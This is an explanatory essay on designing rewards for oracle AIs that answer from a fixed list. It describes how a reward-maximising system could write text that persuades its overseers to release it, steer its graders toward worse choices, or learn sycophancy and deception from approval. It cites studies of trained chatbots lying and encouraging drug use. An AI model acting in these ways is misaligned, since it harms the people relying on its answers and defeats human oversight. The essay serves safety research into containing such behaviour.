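# Reward design for AI systems that answer from a short fixed list

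## An AI that picks from a list and people who grade the pick

An oracle AI can affect the world only by answering questions. It controls no machinery or money, and people decide for themselves what to do with its answers. The reference entry *Oracle AI* on the online forum LessWrong credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea comes from AI safety research, as a response to the fear that a system far more capable than its makers, with different goals from theirs, might be impossible to stop once it could act freely. An oracle would let people use the system's knowledge while taking any action themselves.

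In an early defence of the idea, a mailing-list message titled *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom granted that an unwise user might ask an oracle dangerous questions. But he argued that the same user would presumably otherwise build an unsafe, world-changing AI directly, and that it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to build a friendly AI of that power. *Thinking inside the box*, his 2012 paper with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, examines various methods of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design.

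In one strict version, people write a list of permitted answers beforehand, the system picks one, and people grade the pick. Suppose a foundation has forty research proposals and money for one of them. The system returns the number 17, and the foundation funds proposal 17. A year later, a panel grades the results from 0 to 1, and that grade is the system's reward. Researchers call such a system a low-bandwidth oracle because so little information passes from it to its users. A plainer name is *answerer*.

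### Why an answer is also an action

The foundation in the example spends money because the system returned 17. If the system had returned 23, different scientists would have jobs and different results would appear. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which itself proposes a question-answering system, concedes that an oracle informs the decisions of people who act, so one may regard it as an agent that acts through them.

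Even a system that aims only to be right may do well to make the world more predictable, if it maximises its accuracy over many years. Some forecasts also make themselves true. If depositors at a shaky bank trust an oracle and it forecasts a collapse by Friday, they withdraw their money and the bank collapses. If it forecasts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would be correct, so something about the system other than accuracy will determine which one it gives.

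### The escape model

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described a simple form of the danger in a 2017 paper, revised in 2018. A system on a sealed computer chooses, from a set of possible outputs, the one with the highest expected reward. At least one of those outputs would lead people who read it to release the system, which could then secure the highest possible reward, for instance by taking over the mechanism that delivers it. A system that maximises reward and can find that output will produce it whatever the question was.

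Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good honest answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and that a released system can give itself a reward of 1. A message that aims only at release, and earns nothing when it fails, has a higher expected reward than the honest answer only if it works more than 80% of the time. In free text, however, the system can give the honest answer and add a persuasive paragraph below it. If the paragraph works 1% of the time, and readers don't mark the answer down when it fails, the expected reward is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.802. Under these conditions, any chance of success above zero raises the expected reward, so a system that maximises reward would add the paragraph.

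Two of the model's assumptions could be false. First, there may not be any text that would persuade careful people to release the system. That is easier to believe of short texts than of long ones, and nobody can check every long one. Second, the system may not maximise reward, since training it with rewards does not guarantee that it will pursue them. Armstrong and O'Rorke make pessimistic assumptions on purpose because they want designs that stay safe even if the system is very capable and pursues only its reward.

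One of their two remedies is the list, which leaves the system no room for a persuasive paragraph. A choice among forty proposals carries fewer than six bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), while a message of a thousand letters and spaces can carry more than four thousand. People can also read all forty proposals before they switch the system on, and a proposal that would lead to the system's release could be on the list only if they had put it there themselves. The system still chooses among the approved answers, which gives it some power over what people do next.

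The other remedy changes when the system receives a reward and leaves the length of the answer alone. After the system answers, a random draw decides whether anybody will see the answer. Usually people see it, and the system gets no reward. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone, and only then does the system get a reward. The persuasive paragraph no longer helps, because nobody reads it when the system gets a reward. The answer gets 0.8 with or without it. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this design a counterfactual oracle, because the system chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. However, somebody then has to work out a reward for advice that no one has seen or followed.

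### Episode, reward, judge, erasure

Both designs depend on four terms, and loose usage of any of them lets the original problem back in.

An *episode* is one question, one answer and one reward, and nothing after that counts for the system. If the foundation's answerer collected marks over ten years of funding rounds, it could gain by choosing a proposal this year that made next year's panel more generous or next year's question easier. Rewarding it only for this year's mark removes that incentive.

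The *reward* is a single number that the system receives by the end of the episode. In training, developers use it to make the behaviour that led to it more or less likely to recur. In the escape model, it is the quantity that the system maximises.

*Judges* are the people whose assessment of an answer, or of its results, becomes the reward. They don't have to be the people who act on the answer. The foundation's staff can spend the money while an outside panel grades, and the designer can control how much the panel knows about the staff's decision.

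*Erasure* is the random event in the second remedy. When it occurs, no person sees the answer, and the system receives a reward only in that case. The draw must come after the answer, so that the system chooses before anyone, including the system, can know whether the episode will be rewarded.

### Why people do the grading

For some questions, a program can grade the answers, which leaves no judges for the AI to influence. It can compare mathematics with a known solution or run code, and developers already train language models on rewards from such checks. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, finds that this approach fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks, because no program can verify that the answer is correct. Such tasks include choosing which of forty projects to fund and deciding which criticism of a plan matters most.

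As a partial substitute, developers write a list of explicit criteria, called a rubric. They have a language model mark a response on each criterion, then combine the marks into a single reward. This extends automatic grading to open-ended questions, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the model doing the marking.

Automated grading of research ideas was still poor in 2026. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and whether they would favour adopting it. Automated evaluators, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A smaller model trained on the human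 ratings did much better, beating the leading models by up to 27% and closing the gap to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Models may therefore be able to take over the grading in time, but this one was trained on human ratings, so anything that swayed the raters would also have affected its training.

Armstrong and O'Rorke are not worried by the lack of a definition, and suggest that judges may simply "know it when they see it". For many questions that seems right. A research team that has spent three months on a criticism can usually tell whether it was worth the time, even if nobody on the team could have defined a good criticism in advance. But human graders have biases. The scientists in the study that Evans reports favoured ideas that resembled theirs and valued probability above novelty, and an AI rewarded according to their marks has reason to pick accordingly. A deeper difficulty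 is that the reward depends on what the graders think when they score the answer, and by then they may have lived with its consequences for a year.

Some researchers would rather give up such rewards. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe earlier oracle research as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They propose to train a predictor on a fixed body of data, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. They prove that dangerous predictors are then improbable, given assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are to begin with. The foundation could still ask this predictor how likely the panel is to think well of proposal 17, but could not train it by rewarding it for how proposal 17 turned out. Rewards for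 results are what make an answerer attractive to people who can recognise good advice but cannot specify it.

### The 2019 contest

A safe oracle is of little use unless people can think of questions to ask it. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for questions that would draw useful information out of either kind of oracle without adding to the risk. Entries closed on 31 August 2019. With either design, a user cannot go back and forth with the system to settle what a question means, and a counterfactual oracle's answer may describe a world that the user does not live in. As an example of what was still possible, Armstrong gave a funding problem much like the foundation's, but with a million projects to choose from.

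After seeing some of the entries, Armstrong added a rule that each one had to state the length of its episode and how to calculate the outcome. The oracle would run only once per episode, and anyone who wanted several oracles on the same problem had to explain why that would work. The reward had to arrive before the episode ended, so somebody had to estimate it at that point even if the real outcome came later. Armstrong referred several entrants back to this rule, including one who wanted to know the most likely explanation for the absence of visible alien civilisations. Although the candidate explanations are easy to list, it is very hard to name a date by which a judge could grade the choice.

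Armstrong (2020), in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, announced the winners the following June. A forum member called Wei_Dai won the $350 prize for counterfactual oracles. The best suggestions in that category had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei_Dai also shared the $350 prize for low-bandwidth oracles, for an idea about predicting crime, with William_S, who suggested having the oracle criticise plans. Half of the remaining $300 went to cousin_it, who had found a flaw that appears when several oracles make predictions over overlapping periods. The rest went to evhub and paulfchristiano, who received $50 each, and Gurkenglas and romeostevensit, who received $25 each. All the entries were arguments about hypothetical systems and Armstrong was the only judge, so a prize means that he found an idea useful, not that anyone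 had shown the design to work.

### What the designer has to decide

Armstrong's rule requires a length and a score, but anyone who wants to use an answerer has to make other decisions too. The designer first chooses the list, because it has to exist before the system runs and it contains every output the system can give. Next, the designer chooses what to reward. The foundation could reward the results of proposal 17, how it performs against a proposal drawn at random, or the accuracy of a forecast about it. These options give the answerer different reasons to prefer one number to another.

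The choice of reward determines what the judges have to look at, and so what could sway them. The designer must therefore decide whether the judges learn which proposal the system picked, and when they give their marks. If that protection seems too thin, the designer can score only in randomly chosen episodes, but must then find a way to grade a hidden answer. The reward for each question must also stay separate from the others, and the designer needs some reason to believe that training has produced a system that treats each question separately. How strict to be at each step depends on how much a bare choice from an approved list can affect the judges.

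## How a choice of answer can influence the people who score it

The approved list stops the answerer from writing to its judges, but its choice can still influence them. If a panel grades proposal 17 after a year, its members have known all year that the system picked it, and they may have spent much of that time dealing with the people who ran the project. Either could raise the grade without making the project any better. An answerer that maximises its grade will then prefer projects that influence the panel in these ways.

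### Merit, endorsement and execution

To separate the causes of a grade, imagine that several equally competent panels look at the same project. A panel abroad gets a complete and accurate file on the project and its results, and doesn't know that an AI had anything to do with it. The grade it gives is the project's *merit*. Another panel abroad gets the same file and also learns that the AI picked this project out of the whole list. If that knowledge raises the grade, the extra points are the *endorsement effect*. The foundation's own panel knows about the pick too, but it has also lived with the project for a year. Whatever that year adds to the grade, beyond merit and endorsement, is the *execution effect*. So the answerer's reward is

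score = merit + endorsement effect + execution effect

Each number is an average over the ways the year might go, because the answerer has to choose before any of it happens. Both effects can be negative, since a panel may mark the project down because it resents advice from a machine or because the project disrupts its own offices. The parts always add up to the total, because the execution effect is defined as the remainder. So if judges enjoy a project's hospitality more because they already trust the AI, those points count as execution.

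The split is hardest to apply when judges learn something. If a year of contact convinces the panel that a project's method works, those points belong to merit, because a complete file would have convinced the panel abroad as well. But if the judges care more about rivers after a year of visiting a river project, they may have learned that rivers matter more than they thought, or the project's staff may have won them over, and it is not obvious how anyone would tell. Applying the split therefore requires judging which changes of mind a well-informed outsider would share.

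### Three projects and their grades

Suppose the foundation has cut its list to three projects, and the panel now grades out of 10.

Project A develops a cheap test for lead in drinking water. After a year the test works well in most conditions, and the panel abroad gives it 7. The endorsement effect is 0, because anyone can read the test's error rate, which the AI's opinion doesn't change. The execution effect is also 0, because no judge visits the team's laboratory and the project doesn't affect the judges' lives.

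Project B builds an online digest of new research for people who award grants. Its summaries are readable but often miss the point, and the panel abroad gives it 5. Knowing that the AI picked it adds 1, since some judges assume that the digest must have strengths they haven't noticed. The execution effect is +3, because the foundation's judges have read the digest every morning for a year and the staff have answered their requests within the hour. The judges like the staff, rely on their service, and have absorbed their view of which research matters. The panel abroad could read all of this in the file and still give the digest 5.

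Project C produces a mathematical theory of why fisheries collapse. The panel abroad gives it 6, with little confidence, because it is hard to tell whether the theory is deep or only difficult. When judges know that a very capable AI chose the project, they give it the benefit of the doubt, which adds 2. The execution effect is 0, since the judges read the paper once to grade it and don't think about it otherwise.

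| Project | Merit | Endorsement effect | Execution effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lead test) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| B (research digest) | 5 | +1 | +3 | 9 |
| C (fisheries theory) | 6 | +2 | 0 | 8 |

The answerer picks B, the worst of the three projects. The scores rank the projects in reverse order of merit. The foundation spends a year on B and then gives it a 9, so its records show a success and nobody has a reason to look further.

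If developers train the system on many such grades, picks like B earn more reward than picks like A, so training makes picks like B more common. This can happen even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone.

Let *m* be an option's merit and *d* the sum of its two effects, so that *d* is 0 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. The answerer prefers B to A when *d*(B) − *d*(A) is greater than *m*(A) − *m*(B), which is true here because 4 is greater than 2. Only differences between options matter, so if every project on the list gained 2 points because the judges admire the AI, the ranking would stay the same. The merit that the foundation loses can never exceed the difference between the largest and smallest *d* on the list. In the example, that difference is 4 and the loss is 2. If all the effects were a tenth as large, the scores would be 7, 5.4 and 6.2, and the answerer would pick A.

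At the other extreme, an option could give someone else control over the grading. A commenter under *Contest* imagined an answerer choosing among courses of action when a hostile AI is about to appear. If one course would stop the hostile AI, the answerer would recommend a different one that lets the hostile AI win and set the answerer's reward to the maximum. The answerer would only need to pick the option whose execution leads to the highest grade, without escaping or sending a message.

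### When the best answer survives being given

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had a condition for questions that are free of this problem. They add a blank answer to the list, which stands for the system saying nothing, and call a reward *top answer preserving* if the best answer is the same whether or not the system gives one. In symbols, where *L* is the list, *o* is the answer the system gives, ∅ is the blank answer and *R*(*o′*) is the reward for option *o′*, the condition is

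argmax E[*R*(*o′*) | *o* = ∅] = argmax E[*R*(*o′*)]

E means the expected value, and argmax means the option in *L* for which it is highest. The left side is the option that would score highest if the system gave no answer, and the right side is the option that scores highest when the system gives it.

In their own example, the system picks from a list the company whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward runs from 1 for naming the company that comes first to 0 for the one that comes last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shares of three companies would rise by 6%, 4% and 1% if the system said nothing, and that investors who hear its answer buy shares in the company it names, adding one percentage point to that company's rise. The company at 6% still does best whatever the system says, so the condition holds even though the answer moved the market. If the purchases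 add three points instead, naming the company at 4% lifts it to 7%, which puts it first. The system then has two correct answers, as with the forecasts about the shaky bank, so the condition fails.

Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where the system can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. They write that the system is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

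The foundation's three projects fail the condition. If the system says nothing, it endorses no project, and nobody carries one out on its advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition then requires some way to grade projects that never ran. Merit is the natural choice, and it gives scores of 7, 5 and 6, so the best answer is A. When the system does give an answer, the scores are 7, 9 and 8, and the best answer is B.

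However, a reward can meet the condition and still favor a bad project. Suppose the foundation funds all three projects whatever the system says. The digest would then charm the panel even if the system gave no answer. Without an endorsement the scores would be 7, 8 and 6, so B would score highest with or without an answer, and the reward would count as top answer preserving. The condition detects only the influence that comes from giving the answer, not influence that would have occurred anyway.

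A designer can't easily check this condition either, because that would require reliable merit scores for the whole list, and anyone who had those wouldn't need the answerer. But the condition is sure to hold if the best option leads in merit by more than the gap between the largest and smallest *d*. Project A leads by only 1, and the gap is 4. How often real lists would fail in this way depends on how much a choice alone can influence people, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on that.

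### Feeds that choose from existing posts

The program that ranks a social media feed has a job similar to the answerer's. Other people write the posts, and the program only decides which ones a user sees and in what order. Platforms largely pick the posts they expect to draw views, clicks and comments. If the program changes the people whose reactions it depends on, it does so only by selecting and ordering posts.

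Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on the platform X in the summer of 2023. They moved some American users from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic feed, moved others the other way, and measured their opinions after seven weeks. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they report that people who moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on political opinions ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

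The same people also used the platform more, according to a summary by Nature Asia. The feed changed opinions and increased the reactions that platforms aim for, although the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Moving people off the algorithmic feed had little effect on their views. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed. A year-long project could likewise leave the foundation's judges with new contacts and reading habits that would remain when grading began.

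Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Some kept the platforms' own rankings, while the rest got one of five alternatives designed to promote constructive posts. The researchers then asked people how warmly they felt towards each political party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The alternative rankings reduced the gap in warmth between a person's own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on average. That gap has grown by 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Two of the alternatives had a clear effect individually, and one of those only changed the order of posts.

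That result came after participants had seen 196 million selected posts and comments, or roughly 20,000 each. Stray and colleagues found no effect on seven other outcomes, including well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence. They also describe earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that limited resharing, demoted like-minded sources or restored chronological order, and that did not change political attitudes. However, an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a change of 2.1 degrees in ten days. Selection can therefore influence people, but usually by small amounts, and the effect depends on what the system selects.

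These experiments compared fixed ways of ranking, but an answerer that trains on its grades also learns from people's reactions. Two further experiments deal with that. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that reward engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more extreme items. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) followed a temporary campaign that a large platform intended to do social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and the changes in engagement persisted after the campaign ended. A foundation could have the same problem if it trained its answerer on the grades of one unusually cheerful panel.

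In its simplest form, the effect would be a system raising its own ratings just by showing people more of what it already shows them. *SimUSER* (2025) reproduces this, but only with simulated users. Fifty language-model agents scrolled through a film site that recommended only action and horror, then rated 500 random films. The longer they had scrolled, the higher they tended to rate those genres, while ratings for most other genres fell. This matches what psychologists call the exposure effect, but the language models may just have been imitating it.

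### Chatbots that learn from approval

The evidence on systems that write is more dramatic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. The small model had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds it was lying about failed bookings and encouraging drug use, because the simulated users rated it more highly when it did.

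One set-up by Williams and colleagues is a simple example of an execution effect. A simulated user can't decide whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking, and asks the chatbot. If the user goes ahead, the experience is pleasant at first, and the user's later ratings go up. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. As with project B, the extra reward came from what happened after people followed the advice. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, since they had decided in advance that the harmful choice would raise the ratings.

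They also varied how many users would reward harmful advice. When only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background information, and behaved properly with everyone else. An answerer could similarly pick one project for a panel that is easily impressed and another for a panel that isn't. It could do this even if its answer is a single number, provided that the question or the training data reveals who the judges are.

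*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence from real people on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's approval. In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After training, people approved of the model's answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, depending on the version of the reward, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With one version, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

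In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) undermined much of this. They found in the code that the training process had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The program that supplied the reward was never given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When they repaired one version of the experiment, using a newer model that could read whole stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or repair the other versions, and they don't dispute that rewarding approval gives a system a reason to mislead.

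When the researchers reran the original experiment, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The choice had become almost meaningless, so the reward depended on the argument. A system that can only choose A or B would have no argument to persuade the judge with. When the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones, answering correctly was an easier way to earn the reward than persuasion.

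A commercial product soon had a problem similar to the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

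OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' favourable response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same sort of approval that the update had learned to win. The foundation would have the same problem if it checked its answerer by asking the panel whether last year's pick had been good, because the panel would say that the digest deserved its 9.

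Later experiments suggest that people often prefer a system that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI, which was told to argue for the theory with some people and against it with others. The AI could move people's beliefs in either direition, and those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) also reports that users prefer flattering chatbots and rate them as more trustworthy than others. A system can evidently influence people and also get high marks from them, as in project B.

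### How much of the persuasion lies in the words

The largest comparison between AI and human persuaders suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much it writes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more.

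Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back and coached them with the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The AI's messages had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When it had to write about as much as a debater, and as slowly, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

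The AI could also persuade people to donate money. In a further experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a panel grades a project after a year, the effect of a single persuasive conversation would have had time to fade, but the effect of a service that the panel still reads every morning would not.

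Other experiments removed different parts of the AI's method. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares conversations with single written messages. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, but the written messages still shifted opinions by about 7 points. *Just the Facts* (2026) varies how an AI argues people out of conspiracy theories. The AI did about as well when people knew in advance that it would try to persuade them, and when it treated the exchange as a debate. It did much worse when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

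In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a situation closer to the answerer's, because every option came from a fixed catalogue. They let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the titles for promotion. People took a promoted title nearly three times as often when a chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used the search engine. Both tools offered the same books and could place a title where people would see it, but only the chatbot could argue for it.

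All of these effects come from people who deliberately took part in the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert persuasion with an openly persuasive conversation. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

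The chatbot in the covert group could write anything, but it had to wait for the subject to come up and couldn't make anyone pay attention. This may help explain a puzzle that Tadepalli (2026) raises in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* He accepts that AI out-argues experts in experiments, but finds no evidence that it persuades people on a similar scale in ordinary life.

### What an answerer can still do without writing

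An answerer lacks most of what makes these systems persuasive. It makes no claims, offers no evidence and can't reply to an objection. A feed doesn't argue either, but it makes thousands of choices for each person, while an answerer makes one. If thousands of choices move people's feelings by only a degree or two, one choice by itself is unlikely to have much effect.

The endorsement effect is harder to estimate, because none of these experiments gave people a capable AI's choice with no argument for it and asked them to grade the result. The nearest evidence points to a small effect. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages changed their views by almost 10 points, and it made no difference whether the label named an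 AI or a human expert as the author. But those readers could judge the argument for themselves. A panel that can't understand a theory of fisheries has much less evidence, and a very capable system's choice may be the best it has. The +2 for project C is therefore plausible for work that is hard to judge, but much less plausible for a test with a published error rate.

Execution effects don't depend on the answerer's ability to write, because the chosen project can produce the writing. The digest sends the judges thousands of words a week, and its staff can talk to them, answer their objections and do them favours. If one proposal on the list were to build a chatbot for the foundation's own office, the answerer could expose its judges to a persuasive AI by returning a single number. Even so, the +3 for project B is a large effect, at 30% of the scale. The open conversation in Velez, Nikolovski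 and Kalla's experiment moved opinion by 21 points, though the scales differ, so the comparison is loose. A project would need unusually close contact with its judges to have an effect as large as +3, and most projects on an ordinary list have no contact with them.

The list also changes how a system's influence grows as it becomes more capable. A system that writes freely can find better arguments as it improves, so its influence may keep growing, and nobody knows where it would stop. A system that chooses from the list can't make the digest more charming and can only get better at predicting which project the judges will end up liking most. Its reputation may grow, and with it the endorsement effect, but the execution effects depend on what people put on the list. If no project could move the panel by more than half a point in either direction, for whatever reason, the foundation would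 lose at most one point of merit even if the system predicted every grade perfectly. If a single project could take over the grading, that guarantee would no longer hold, and a more capable system would be more likely to find that project.

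## Writing the answer list

The reward affects which item the system returns, but it can't add to the list or change the items on it. So before choosing a reward, the designer can check whether each item would be tolerable even if the system picked it for the worst possible reason. If the foundation could tolerate funding any of its forty proposals, even one chosen by a malicious adviser, a badly designed reward would waste some money and a year. If one proposal would do serious harm, the foundation is relying on the reward never to favour it.

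The digest, the lead test and the fisheries theory have merits of 5, 7 and 6. Whatever the reward, and however large the effects on the judges, the foundation can lose at most 2 points of merit when an answerer chooses among them, because that is the gap between the best and the worst. But this limit assumes that the scale covers everything that could go wrong. A proposal could do far more harm than a panel's lowest grade, 0, can represent. The designer has to find any such proposal and take it off the list, but can leave merely mediocre ones on it.

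### Eleven answers or a hundred and one

In 2019 Armstrong tested several oracle designs on a small simulated problem. Each turn, a program published a prediction *x* between −5 and 5. The simulated world then produced a number *y* that depended on *x*, and the program's loss was the squared difference between the two. The predictions −2 and 4 were self-fulfilling, because publishing either one made *y* average that value. The standard deviation of *y* was 0 for *x* up to −2.5, 1 from there to *x* = 1, and equal to *x* beyond that. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where *y* matched the prediction exactly, to represent an output that hacks the set-up or tricks the people running it.

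The simplest program ignored its own influence. It began with a random guess, then predicted the average of every *y* it had seen. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. In 69.3% of the runs it settled on 4, where the large random variation gives an average loss of 16. In the rest it fell to −5, the lowest value allowed, and stayed there with a loss of 9. It did better while it was still learning than after it had settled.

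A low-bandwidth program could publish only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spent 1,000 turns trying them in rotation, then spent the remaining 9,000 repeating whichever had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of 1,000 runs and −3 in the other 49.7%. Both have an expected loss of 1. At −2 the prediction is right on average but *y* varies, while at −3 *y* is always −4, so the prediction is always off by 1.

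Armstrong then gave the same method 101 values, in steps of 0.1. This program found −2.5, which has a loss of 0.25, the lowest available without cheating. It also found 2.5, which has a loss of 0, and published that value for the rest of the run.

The last program was a counterfactual oracle. On one turn in ten, an erasure replaced the published number with 0, whatever the program had predicted, and the program learned only from those turns. When the published number is 0, *y* averages 1, so the program's prediction settled on 1. The cheat didn't help it, because 2.5 was never published on the turns it learned from.

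The program with 11 values avoided the cheat only because 2.5 isn't a whole number. If Armstrong had replaced 3 with 2.5, the list would still have had 11 items and the program would have cheated. If he had instead deleted 2.5 from the long list, the program would have chosen −2.5, with a quarter of the loss it had with the short list, provided the cheating region was too narrow to include 2.4 or 2.6. The list's content protects people, while its length only affects how likely it is to include a cheat. Armstrong knew where the cheat was because he had put it there, but the foundation would have to read the proposals to find any harmful ones.

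### How length adds to the risk

Suppose that reviewers have read every proposal, and that each one they approve still has a small probability *p* of being harmful in a way that nobody noticed. If these probabilities are independent, one proposal is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that the list contains at least one harmful proposal is therefore

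1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Options on the list | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the foundation picked a proposal at random, the risk would be *p* regardless of the list's length. The figures in the table apply to a system that picks a harmful proposal whenever the list contains one. This assumption is pessimistic, but it is right for a proposal that would take over the grading, since that proposal would earn the highest reward.

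Even without the independence assumption, the chance of having at least one harmful option can't exceed *n* × *p*, which is 1.6% for sixteen options. If harmful proposals come in clusters, perhaps because one applicant sent in several versions of the same idea, the chance is lower than the formula gives. The main difficulty is *p*, which nobody can measure for a kind of harm that has never happened. It also probably rises as the list gets longer, because reviewers have less time for each item. A thousand hours of reviewing allows 25 hours for each of forty proposals, but less than four seconds for each of a million.

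Language models already have a version of this problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deals with best-of-N, a method in which one model writes N responses, a second model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This goes wrong when the scores are accurate only for typical responses, because a larger N gives more chances for a strange response that the second model overrates. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from each score, small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. The foundation could do something cruder by hand and drop proposals unlike any its panel has graded, but it would lose some of its most original proposals.

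### Random choice among good options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit selection, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her system, a quantilizer, ranks possible actions by how well it expects them to turn out, then picks at random from the top few per cent. The percentage is a share of a base distribution, such as the actions people might ordinarily take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. Picking from the top 10% can't make any action more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

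Suppose the foundation has 1,000 proposals, one of them harmful, and the reward ranks the harmful one first. A system that maximises reward will pick it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top hundred has a 1% chance of picking it. The foundation could get the same protection by drawing ten proposals at random and letting the answerer choose among them, because the harmful one would have a 1% chance of being drawn. The quantilizer gets better results at that level of risk, since its pick ranks about 50th on average, while the best of ten random proposals ranks about 91st. This agrees with Taylor's proof that no other method does better under the same kind of limit on harm.

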